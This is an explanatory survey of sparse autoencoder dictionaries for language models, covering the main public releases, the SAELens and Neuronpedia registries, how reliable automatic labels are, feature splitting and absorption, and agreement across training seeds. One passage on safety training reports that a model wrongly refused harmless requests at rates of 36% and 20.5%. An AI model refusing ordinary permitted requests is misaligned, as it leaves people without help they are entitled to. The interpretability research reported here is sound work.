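Here f_s(x) is the encoder's value for latent s before TopK, and the sum covers the latents linked to the unwanted language. α is the latent's average value on text in the language of the training example. The term for each latent is zero when f_s(x) is at or below α and grows as f_s(x) rises above α. The dictionary is needed only during training, so the finished model runs as usual.

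The team compared this with plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning followed by GRPO (a reinforcement learning method), and fine-tuning with a different penalty. The table gives the share of responses that contained unwanted text after training on the larger of two datasets.

| | Plain fine-tuning | With GRPO | With a penalty | With the latent term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, Chinese | 0.81% | 0.66% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
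| Qwen3 1.7B, Korean | 0.36% | 0.34% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.70% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3 8B, Korean | 0.43% | 0.22% | 0.23% | 0.07% |

The latent term had the lowest rate in 11 of 12 comparisons on these two models, counting those for Russian and the smaller dataset. Its lead was large on the 1.7B model, but for Chinese on the 8B model it was only four responses in 10,000. The team gives no error ranges, so a difference that small may be due to chance. The latent term had mixed effects on other abilities. On the 8B model, it lowered MMLU accuracy from 52.2% to 50.1% and raised the score on the programming test HumanEval from 95.9% to 98.3%.

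The paper describes two more uses in training. For safety training, the team looked for safety-related latents that the existing examples never activated, and had a language model write new examples to activate them. Trained on 4,000 real examples and 4,000 synthetic ones, Qwen3 8B reached a safety accuracy of 77.75%, compared with 72% when the synthetic examples did not target particular latents. The gain came entirely from harmless requests, where wrongful refusals fell from 36% to 20.5%. The success rate of harmful requests rose from 20% to 24%.

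The other use addresses endless repetition, which is too rare for reinforcement learning to correct easily. The latents responsible are also active when a model repeats something for a good reason, such as quoting a question, so the team could not suppress them during training. Instead, it steered the model into repeating itself in one answer from each group of practice answers, so that training could discourage the behaviour. On all three models tested, this reduced repetition much more than the same training without steered answers. Examples from a script that pasted the same sentence many times might have worked as well, but the team did not report trying this.

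### Smaller releases

Other groups have filled some of the gaps in Qwen-Scope. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2026) describes dictionaries for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. They cover attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream, and their training text, FineWeb-Edu, is public.

*REINS-SAE* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is much better documented than Qwen-Scope, although it is far smaller. It has one BatchTopK dictionary for every layer of the Qwen3.5 2B and 4B base models, with an average of 128 active latents per token. Ding and colleagues trained each on 350 million tokens, 300 million from the Pile and the rest from two safety datasets. In their card, they report the average reconstruction error (9.5% for the 2B model and 11% for the 4B) and the share of dead latents (0.3% and 0.6%), and warn that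 these numbers do not establish what any latent means. The licence is Apache 2.0, so people who can't accept Qwen-Scope's terms could use the 2B set instead, though it has half as many latents per layer.

*Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, an independent project despite its name, covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model. It was made to help train a draft model, a small model that proposes tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Each dictionary has 40,960 latents and was trained on 110 million tokens of code, and the FVU ranges from 0.06 to 0.23. The release also includes earlier versions trained on 50 million tokens, which are recommended on the card as better at reconstructing the model's written thinking. More training on code apparently made the dictionaries worse at other text. There is no licence on the card.

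In September 2025, Andy Arditi published residual-stream dictionaries with 131K latents for gpt-oss-20b, an open mixture-of-experts model that OpenAI had released earlier that year, according to Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B*. The dictionaries have automatic labels, but Neuronpedia's *gpt-oss-20b · 15-resid-post-aa* shows "No Configuration Found" in place of the training settings. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports that activations in gpt-oss-20b are up to about 34 times as large as in the other models tested, and that dictionaries with an L1 penalty needed a penalty strength of 300 or 700, compared with 3 for Google's Gemma 4 26B. Arditi probably avoided this difficulty by using BatchTopK, which has no penalty strength to adjust.

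Training a dictionary for a single layer now takes very little work. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) took about four hours, including collecting the activations. Kroonen AI's *Mapping the Mind of Qwen 3.5 9B* reports that it was trained on about 50 million tokens, while Gemma Scope's dictionaries were trained on at least 4 billion.

The usual scores may not show whether a dictionary was trained on enough text. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a 64K dictionary for Qwen3 8B recovered 98.4% of the model's loss after training on 5 million randomly chosen tokens, and 98.9% after 500 million. The automatic interpretability scores were also close, at 0.852 and 0.866. According to the paper's subtitle, good functional scores do not guarantee reproducible features, so users of a release trained on little text should be cautious about treating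 its latents as facts about the model.

Researchers may need a dictionary with different settings even when a public one exists. *SAEPO* (2026) uses a new dictionary for the Qwen3 1.7B base model in its reinforcement learning experiments, although Qwen-Scope already covers that model. The new dictionary averages 8 active latents per token, compared with 50 or 100 in Qwen-Scope's.

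## SAELens and Neuronpedia as registries

To use a dictionary straight from its files, a user has to find the right folder on Hugging Face, rebuild the activation rule, and work out what each latent responds to. Two linked projects, SAELens and Neuronpedia, save users most of this work. SAELens has a list of released dictionaries that it can download and run, and Neuronpedia has pages for individual latents. Neuronpedia covers all seven main suites at least in part, from OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries to Qwen-Scope.

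### Following latent 1216

Latent 1216 of Gemma Scope's layer-20 dictionary, which seems to respond to the phrase "as well as", is a convenient example. Going by the naming pattern in the documentation of SAELens, two lines of code load the dictionary and read the latent:

```
sae = SAE.from_pretrained("gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical", "layer_20/width_16k/canonical")
strength = sae.encode(activations)[..., 1216]
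```

The library looks up the two names in a file called `pretrained_saes.yaml`, downloads the matching weights from Hugging Face, and builds the encoder and decoder. `activations` stands for the vectors that layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B outputs for a prompt. The user records these with another tool, such as Hugging Face's Transformers library. For a prompt of 12 tokens, the encoder returns 12 rows of 16,384 numbers, and column 1216 contains the latent's strength on each token.

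The same call also loads dictionaries that aren't on the list, if they were trained with SAELens and uploaded to Hugging Face. Other formats need a custom loader. Sample code on model cards is less dependable. Google wrote its Gemma Scope example for an older version of the call, which returned three objects instead of one, and the snippet for the Gemma Scope 2 chat dictionaries has placeholders where the names should be.

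On Neuronpedia, the address of the same latent ends in `gemma-2-2b/20-gemmascope-res-16k/1216`, which identifies the model, the dictionary and the latent, in that order. According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a latent's page shows the excerpts that activate it most strongly, how often it fires, the output tokens it promotes and suppresses, and usually an automatic label. Putting `/api/feature/` in front of that path returns the data in machine-readable form.

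The page also has a box where visitors can test the latent on new text without code or a GPU. Some labels for latent 1216 are about "as well as", while others are about comparisons of quantities more broadly. A visitor could try a sentence with "as well as", another with "in addition to", and a third with "twice as many as". If only the first activates the latent, the narrow label is probably right.

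The three places where this latent can be found have different names for it.

| Place | Name of the dictionary |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face | `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res`, folder `layer_20/width_16k/average_l0_71` |
| SAELens | `gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical`, entry `layer_20/width_16k/canonical` |
| Neuronpedia | `gemma-2-2b`, `20-gemmascope-res-16k` |

Only the first name includes the L0. The SAELens entry should lead to the same file if no other version at this layer has an L0 closer to 100, but a user should check this. Latent 1216 in a dictionary with a different L0 may be unrelated to "as well as", so a paper that gives only the layer, width and index does not fully identify its latent.

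Layer numbers can mislead too. An older page of the SAELens documentation shows how to load a GPT-2 dictionary called `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre`, which reads the residual stream before layer 8. Gemma Scope's residual dictionaries read it after the layer they are named for. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* gives the format of its identifiers as layer, description and author, with no separate field for whether a dictionary reads before or after the layer.

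### Size, staff and money

In November 2026, Neuronpedia's homepage listed 37 releases and 43 models. About ten of the releases were not sparse autoencoder suites, such as a browser for attention heads. The list also omitted Joseph Bloom's dictionaries for the first Gemma 2B, although they have Neuronpedia pages, such as *gemma-2b · 6-res-jb*.

Neuronpedia probably holds well over 100 million latents. Its homepage offers search over more than 50 million latents and vectors, but that figure is probably out of date. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) counted over 60 million latents, features and concepts in March 2025, and Chanin and colleagues put Gemma Scope 2 alone at over 64 million in January 2026.

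SAELens had 18,241 downloads a week at the start of May 2026, according to *sae-lens*, DepScope's page of statistics for the package. This count includes automated installations, so the library likely has far fewer users.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small, with a game in which players wrote explanations. In early 2024, under Bloom's direction, the project dropped the game and turned to supporting researchers. *Announcing Neuronpedia* describes Lin as then working full-time on a year of funding from the Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. Bloom, Curt Tigges, Anthony Duong and David Chanin maintain SAELens, according to a copy of its README on Ecosyste.ms, and Chanin is the active developer.

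SAELens and Neuronpedia now belong to one organisation, Decode. Neuronpedia's homepage lists Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Anthropic and Manifund among its supporters. Decode's donation page lists Ashgro Inc as the organisation's host but gives no budget or hosting cost. Storage is unlikely to be the main expense. Neuronpedia holds a little over five terabytes of data, which would cost on the order of $100 a month to keep as plain files in the cloud. Salaries and the GPUs that run models for live tests must cost far more.

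### What a default does

By using "canonical" in the SAELens call, users can load a dictionary without choosing an average L0. For the million-latent dictionaries at layer 12, Google's folder has versions with an average L0 of 19, 26, 58, 107 and 207, among others. The canonical version is the one closest to 100.

Google expects the canonical Gemma Scope dictionaries to be reasonably useful for most tasks, but for Gemma Scope 2 it recommends an L0 of 30 to 60. That advice may not apply to the older dictionaries, because the two suites differ in model and training. Still, a sparser dictionary than the default is worth trying when the aim is a short explanation.

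The definition also depends on a file that Google does not control. Google's card refers to SAELens's list as of 22 October 2024. Google removed a subfolder called `canonical` from its own repository, according to the history of the layer-12 folder. If SAELens's maintainers changed an entry, the same call would load different weights. Authors can avoid this problem by giving the full Hugging Face path.

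Neuronpedia offers a still smaller choice of dictionaries, because preparing pages for each one takes time. According to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, its pages for gpt-oss-20b cover the `trainer_0` dictionaries from Andy Arditi's repository. A researcher who prefers another set has to run it without the site's examples and labels. Gemma Scope 2 came out in December 2025, and some of its Neuronpedia pages and labels were still unfinished at the end of January.

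Some evidence suggests that availability affects use. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reports that visitors had made almost 5,000 attribution graphs on Neuronpedia by June 2025. At that time the site could generate them only for Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope's transcoders. Some visitors might have chosen that model anyway, but to use another they had to make the graph elsewhere and upload it.

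In return, researchers who load the same file share a numbering, so two groups writing about latent 1216 mean the same direction. A sceptical reader can open that latent's page and try a counterexample. If each group trained its own dictionary, the reader would first have to obtain the weights and then find the latent.

### How far to trust the labels

According to Neuronpedia's documentation, GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 writes labels from a latent's top activations. Some labels also have a score of up to 100 from one of these models. Visitors can vote on a label or add their own.

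Lin introduced a newer labelling method in June 2025 because the older one often missed what a latent does to the output. For example, even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the old instructions, labelled one Gemma Scope transcoder latent (layer 20, number 14110) "citation numbers". In that latent's strongest examples, the token after the activation was always "8", and the new method's label is "say 8". Another latent (layer 21, number 5943) had an old label that mixed locations, political words and code. The output tokens it promotes are all cities, and its new label is "cities".

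Neuronpedia's *np_max-act-logits* gives the settings for this labelling method. The labelling model receives 24 tokens around each top activation, the activating token, and the ten output tokens that the latent promotes most. Lin supports the method with a few examples but gives no accuracy scores. He expects it may do worse on subtle patterns that run over longer texts, although he had not found a clear case.

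Both methods rely on the strongest activations, and Paulo and colleagues found that labels written this way often fail on weaker ones. Latent 1216 is active about 7,400 times in Neuronpedia's sample, so a label based on even fifty top excerpts would draw on less than 1% of those cases. *NeuronScope* (2026), a system that explains neurons using several cooperating language models, uses explanations from high-activation examples only as a first step and calls them "broad raw explanations".

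Players of Neuronpedia's early game wrote more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's, according to Lin. This suggests the early automatic labels were far from the best available. But a language model scored the explanations and the game had leaderboards, so some players may have learned to write what the model scored highly. Single neurons are also harder to describe than most latents.

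A wrong label does more damage on a shared site than in one group's notes, because people use labels to find latents. One kind of search on Neuronpedia compares a query with the text of the labels. If a latent for producing the digit 8 were labeled as being about citations, it would turn up in a search for citations, and a researcher interested in digits might never see it. Any paper that chose its latents this way could miss it too. The other kind of search runs the user's text through the model and ranks latents by activation, so it does not depend on labels.

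Labels also change. In November 2025, Neuronpedia rewrote many Gemma Scope labels with a new explainer, including the ones for the layer-20 dictionary in the example. Pages usually give the method and the labelling model next to each label, and a paper that quotes a label should include both.

### Who checks a dictionary

According to Neuronpedia's *Upload Your SAEs*, the form for submitting a dictionary takes under five minutes, submitters get a reply within 72 hours, and the upload is "somewhat manual". Someone therefore handles each submission, but the page sets no minimum standard for reconstruction or interpretability, so a listing is not a sign of quality. The lack of a standard is defensible for a research archive, where a poor dictionary may be worth studying.

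The information on Neuronpedia varies from page to page. The page for a latent in a Qwen3 4B transcoder gives the source file, the site in the model and the number of latents (163,840). The page for a latent in a Gemma 2 2B cross-layer transcoder shows the label "circuit" and the message "No Configuration Found". A third latent's page gives the label "documentation links and related topics" and a firing rate of 0.006%, but no example activations, so a visitor cannot check the label against any text.

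Some dictionary pages include SAEBench scores, which are more useful than a list of settings alone. The scores are provisional. Karvonen et al. released a first set in December 2024 and revised the benchmark in March 2025, adding evaluations that changed some of the earlier findings. Neuronpedia keeps the two sets of results as separate releases, so a score quoted from the site needs a date.

The original announcement of a dictionary can be more informative than its registry entry. Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* lists the variance explained, the L0 and the share of live latents for each layer. Only 80% of latents in the first layer were alive, so one index in five there refers to a dead latent. A user who starts with the code that loads the dictionary could easily miss this.

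SAELens's list has had mistakes. Its change log, as copied on Safety CLI, includes corrections to the width of Llama Scope's wider dictionaries and to the Gemma 2 paths. The list is public, so anyone can find and report such errors, but people who installed an earlier version keep the wrong entry until they update.

Neuronpedia also decides which releases to feature on its homepage. Anthropic or its fellowship programme produced five of the nine featured in November 2026, and Anthropic helps fund the site. A place on the homepage is not an independent judgement of merit, although these releases may well be the most useful to visitors.

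### If a host or maintainer stops

The weights are on Hugging Face, so they would remain available if either project closed. Lin open-sourced Neuronpedia's code and released more than 4 TB of data on 31 March 2025, both under the MIT licence according to Decode's donation page. Anyone can run a public or private copy and load the exported examples and labels into it. Ecosyste.ms counted 98 forks of the code in April 2026, although many may never have run as working sites.

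This is better protection than Goodfire's users had when the company retired its API. But an export does not keep the live service running, because testing, steering and search by activation require GPUs with the models loaded, and somebody has to pay for them. Links in published papers point to Neuronpedia's own address, so they would break if the site closed, even if another group hosted the same data.

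The registries are more likely to be neglected than to close suddenly, because they depend heavily on a few people. Chanin develops SAELens and also trained the dictionaries in five of the releases on Neuronpedia's homepage. If nobody updated the list, users would have to write a loader for each suite released in a new format, and existing entries would fail whenever a laboratory moved or renamed its files.

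## What dictionaries of several widths and seeds show

Latent 1216 came from one training run at one width, so its Neuronpedia page and label don't show that "as well as" is a part of Gemma 2 2B. If a wider dictionary for the same layer, or a second run from another random seed, has no such latent, the latent may be a product of the run rather than a unit of the model. Users can test this with dictionaries that are the same, or nearly so, except for one setting.

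Three sets of dictionaries vary the width. Gemma Scope includes several widths at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) uses eight dictionaries of different widths for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, probably co-author Joseph Bloom's series. For SAEBench, Karvonen et al. trained dictionaries for every combination of seven architectures, three widths, two models and six sparsity levels, for a total of 252 according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).

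| Set | Where | Widths | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16K to 524K, and 1M | 4 billion training tokens at 16K, 16 billion at 1M, 8 billion between |
| GPT-2 series | GPT-2 small, layer 8 | 768 to 98,304, doubling each time | L0 varies from 35 to 44 |
| SAEBench | Gemma 2 2B, layer 12; Pythia 160M, layer 8 | 4K, 16K, 65K | Architecture and sparsity, by design |

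In the GPT-2 series and SAEBench, dictionaries of every width were trained on the same amount of text, so each latent in a wide dictionary had fewer training examples. Some of the apparent effect of width may therefore be due to less training per latent.

### Splitting and absorption

The best-known effect of width is feature splitting, where one latent of a narrow dictionary corresponds to several more specific ones in a wider dictionary. In an early example from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

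Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for splitting in Gemma Scope using a task whose answer is always known, naming the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word such as "dog", and recorded the residual stream at the new word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the whole activation vector, and found the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

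Some letters had more than one latent. In a 16K dictionary for layer 0, latent 7112 responds to words that begin with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 to words that begin with a capital "L". The team added latents to a classifier one at a time and counted a letter as split if a second latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. This kind of splitting does little harm, because a user can find both latents and see what each one does.

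Absorption, where a specific latent takes over some cases from a general one, is harder to notice. In a 16K dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 responds to words that begin with "s", with an F1 of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to forms of "short", is active instead.

Latent 1085 represents both the word "short" and the fact that it starts with "s". Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for "s", about a fifth of latent 6510's. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) But latent 1085 is about five times as strong on "short" as latent 6510 is on other words, so it adds about as much of the "starts with s" direction. Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction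 from latent 1085, switching off what remained had no significant effect.

They also reproduced absorption in a toy model with four features at right angles and a dictionary of four latents. When the features occurred independently, training recovered all four. They then made feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, as "short" occurs only among words that begin with "s". One latent now responded to feature 0 except when feature 1 was present, and another output the sum of the two features. The dictionary already had one latent per feature, so choosing a better width cannot prevent absorption in every case.

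To measure absorption in real dictionaries, the team looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the letter's latents. They counted a word as absorbed if one other latent was aligned with the probe and mattered much more to the answer than the rest. The absorption rate rose with width and sparsity. The measured rate is probably an underestimate, because the method misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent is only weakened. The method also stops working after layer 17, because attention has by then moved the letter information to a later position.

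Absorption occurred in every dictionary the team tested, including those it trained on small Qwen and Llama models. No Gemma Scope dictionary matched the probes. Latents in the sparsest dictionaries tended to be right when active but to miss many words, and those in the least sparse had the opposite problem.

SAEBench extends the comparison to other architectures. From 4K to 65K latents, reconstruction and automatic interpretability scores generally improved, while absorption got worse for every architecture, though only slightly for Matryoshka. Another test starts with a classifier that should predict a person's profession but has also learned to rely on gender. Karvonen et al. switched off a fixed number of latents related to gender and measured how much the classifier improved. Wider dictionaries generally did worse, again except for Matryoshka. The pattern remained when they switched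 off larger sets of latents, so wide dictionaries probably divide a concept like gender among more latents.

A wider dictionary can have latents that are easier to describe individually but together separate concepts less cleanly. This result depends on the model, however. On Pythia 160M, the advantage of Matryoshka dictionaries in the gender test disappeared, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and gender poorly.

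### Stitching a wide dictionary into a narrow one

Leask and colleagues tested whether a wide dictionary is just a more detailed version of a narrow one, as it would be if splitting were the only effect of width. An SAE's output is a sum of one term per latent, so they could add a latent from a wide dictionary to a narrow one and measure the reconstruction error again. If the error falls, the latent contributes something the narrow dictionary lacked, and if it rises, the latent duplicates something the narrow dictionary already represents.

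Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation, so the team sorted them by direction. A latent with decoder direction d_i counts as novel if

max_j cos(d_i, d′_j) < θ

where d′_j runs over all the directions in the narrow dictionary. Otherwise it is a reconstruction latent, a refined version of something already there. The team set θ to 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma Scope after looking at which latents lowered the error. The share of latents that counts as novel therefore depends partly on a cutoff chosen by hand.

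Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. Adding these 657 latents to the smallest dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%, roughly half of the gap of about 18% between the two dictionaries. Replacing groups of the smallest dictionary's original latents with their refined versions from the larger one then lowered L0 and completed the conversion to the larger dictionary. The procedure also worked between Gemma Scope's 16K and 32K dictionaries for layer 12.

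One of the novel latents responds to "make sure". The closest directions in the smallest dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The narrow dictionary's error is higher than the wide one's by 0.48 on text where the latent is inactive and by 0.77 where it is active. The other novel latents showed a similar pattern on average, which is good evidence that the narrow dictionary is missing information rather than just describing it more coarsely.

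A 128K dictionary in Llama Scope has a latent for Brexit that the 32K one lacks, so someone who wants a single Brexit latent needs the wider dictionary. The 32K dictionary may still represent the concept with separate latents for Britain, the European Union and leaving. Adding the Brexit latent to the 32K dictionary and measuring the error on articles about Brexit would help to test this. Width may not be the cause of the difference, because a second 32K run, which Llama Scope does not include, might have found a Brexit latent by chance.

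Training rewards combining concepts in this way. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can represent a blue square with two active latents, one for blue and one for square. A dictionary of nine can have a latent for each combination, so it needs only one active latent. The second is sparser but no more fundamental. As this explanation predicts, some latents from wide GPT-2 dictionaries were highly similar to several latents from narrow ones.

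To take such combinations apart, the team trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents, about four of which were active for each direction. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. It split one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

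A language model given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked that latent out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The task was fairly easy, though, because the four wrong options were random latents. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so nearly half of what distinguishes one latent from another is missing from these breakdowns. The model under study might store Einstein as one unit whose direction happens to overlap with those for science and Germany. The breakdown refutes the claim that latents are indivisible, but it does not show that the model computes with the pieces.

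The better evidence is that the meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. Latents in a wide dictionary therefore seem to be built partly from the ones a narrow dictionary finds. They conclude that no single width gives a complete list of basic features, and recommend trying several widths for each task. They are unsure whether a canonical set of units exists.

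### Two runs that differ only in the seed

Researchers choose the width, but the seed is arbitrary, so any difference between two seeds must come from the training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK dictionaries on the same model and text, in the same order and with the same settings, but with different starting weights.

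Latents have no natural order, so latent 50 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 9,000 in the other, and the two lists have to be matched before the dictionaries can be compared. In a small example, each dictionary has three latents whose directions are unit vectors in three dimensions, so the cosine similarity of two directions is their dot product.

| | B1 = (0.96, 0, 0.28) | B2 = (0.80, 0.60, 0) | B3 = (0, 0.28, 0.96) |
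|---|---|---|---|
| A1 = (1, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0 |
| A2 = (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| A3 = (0, 0, 1) | 0.28 | 0 | 0.96 |

The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3, for a total of 2.52. With a cutoff of 0.7, two of the three pairs count as shared, and A2 and B2 are "orphans". B2 is closer to A1 (0.80) than to A2, but A1 is paired with B1, which is closer still. A looser method that matches every latent to its nearest neighbour would count B2 as shared.

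Paulo and Belrose matched the latents of two dictionaries once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. For dictionaries of 32,768 latents on an MLP of Pythia 160M, 42% of the latents were shared. For dictionaries of 131,072 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, 30% were. Using nearest neighbours instead hardly changed the share, so the strict matching does not explain why so few latents were shared.

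These shares are still far above chance. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 32,768 others would have a similarity of only about 0.15. The two runs clearly have many latents in common, but most latents in one have no close match in the other.

When Paulo and Belrose trained dictionaries with nine different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a dictionary still had no partner in any of the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that training and pooling more dictionaries would still leave some latents unmatched.

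Latents found in more runs had better automatic labels on average, but some orphans also had very good ones, so orphans are not simply noise. One orphan responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on detection. The latent matched to it in the other run responds to short fragments inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was 0.10, no better than chance. A clear label therefore does not show that a second run would find the same latent.

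Paulo and Belrose found that on Pythia, wider dictionaries agreed less across seeds than narrower ones. If runs differed because the model has many more features than a dictionary has room for, and each run finds a different selection, wider dictionaries should agree more. The result counts against that explanation, though not decisively, because agreement also rose with longer training. All the widths were trained on the same amount of text, so the wider dictionaries may have needed more. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

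Earlier results had looked much more consistent across training runs. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to the choice between two seeds, even though the seed also changed the text sample. Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of equal width and found close matches for 94% of the latents. Those dictionaries were mostly narrower than the ones Paulo and Belrose trained, and used ReLU with an L1 penalty instead of TopK. On GPT-2, Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement between ReLU dictionaries than between TopK ones, so the older and newer results probably do not conflict.

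### Which latents come back

The most direct reply comes from Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, who argue that dictionaries can be made consistent and that researchers should report how consistent theirs are. Their measure is the average similarity of the matched pairs:

consistency = (1/M) Σ_i |cos(d_i, d′_i)|

Here d′_i is the partner of d_i, and M is the number of latents. TopK dictionaries with 16,384 latents for layer 8 of Pythia 160M scored 0.80. This score is an average over pairs, not the fraction of latents that were shared. In the example with three latents, the average is 0.84 although only two of the three pairs pass the cutoff. Song and colleagues picked the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to what is achievable than to what a typical release would score.

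Their results suggest more agreement than Paulo and Belrose found. About 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. However, the dictionaries were half as wide and covered the residual stream instead of an MLP, and the matching used only decoder directions.

Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent architectures on Pythia, while Paulo and Belrose found TopK less consistent than ReLU on GPT-2. Part of the difference may come from how each paper measures consistency and tunes its dictionaries. Song and colleagues used the best settings for each architecture, and their ReLU dictionaries had many very rare latents, which lowered their average consistency. Until someone compares the architectures on one model with both measures, a release's activation rule is a poor guide to how repeatable its latents are.

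How often a latent is active is a better guide.

| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Latent 1216 is active on 0.157% of tokens, or 1,570 per million, so it would have a fairly good chance of reappearing in another run, though this table is only a rough guide because it is for a different model. A latent for a rare danger, such as requests about a particular poison, would probably fall in the top rows, where agreement is worst. Even a frequently active latent may not reappear, since Paulo and Belrose found many orphans that were active more often than latents present in all nine runs.

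Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect consistency. Any two TopK dictionaries must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if no two different sets of K active latents produce the same output, reconstruction is perfect, and the data cover enough combinations of latents. Real dictionaries don't meet these conditions, because their reconstruction is never perfect and there are too many possible combinations for the data to cover enough of them.

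Their experiments on synthetic data are more useful for interpreting the disagreement, because the true features are known. With 80 true features and 160 latents, each dictionary matched the true features well (0.95), but two runs matched each other less well (0.77). Several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and different runs learned different ones. With 80 latents for 800 true features, both scores were lower, at 0.75 and 0.60. So two runs can disagree even when both have learned real features, and a low consistency score alone does not show whether a dictionary is too wide or too narrow.

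*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that each latent has a similar counterpart in an independent training run. Latents with a high probability account for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Most of the others activate rarely, respond to surface details of the text, and have little effect individually.

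Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents reflect structure that recurs across runs. For example, if a model represents something in a plane with no preferred axes, two training runs may learn different pairs of directions that span that plane. Few of the latents would then match, even though both runs found the same plane in the model. Weekdays might be a real case, since earlier work cited by Leask and colleagues found a cluster of GPT-2 latents that arranges them in a circle.

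### Changing the training to get more agreement

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, try to remove some of the freedom that lets runs drift apart. In an ordinary SAE, a latent can detect one direction and write a quite different one. They require the encoder row w_i and the decoder column d_i of every latent to satisfy

w_i · d_i = 1

This means that adding one unit of a latent's own output to the activation vector raises the encoder's value for that latent by exactly one, before the activation rule. The constraint needs no extra penalty in the loss. Training adjusts a free vector a_i, and the encoder row follows from it:

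w_i = a_i + α_i d_i, with α_i = (1 − a_i · d_i) / ‖d_i‖²

The idea came from measuring w_i · d_i in ordinary dictionaries, where the values clustered near 1 and near 0. Latents with higher values were more likely to recur in another dictionary (correlation 0.65) and somewhat more likely to have a good automatic label (0.32). After undoing any rescaling of the weights, users can calculate this product for any released SAE without a second training run and get a rough idea of which latents to be wary of.

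On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65K latents and K = 20, pairs of aligned dictionaries agreed more than pairs of ordinary ones throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung also report almost no dead latents and better reconstruction. But their main experiments used only 50 million tokens, while Gemma Scope used billions. Agreement between ordinary dictionaries also improves with training, so the advantage could shrink in a run of that length.

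More agreement is not always better. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, produces nearly the same directions every time, but few people would call them the units of a language model. Agreement can also come from a shared starting point. Brzozowski and Chung argue that this explains the stability reported for archetypal SAEs, whose runs all began from the same clusters of data.

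The first Gemma Scope also cannot be used to measure how much latents depend on the seed, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in it started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed helped Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov match Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers in a 2024 study.

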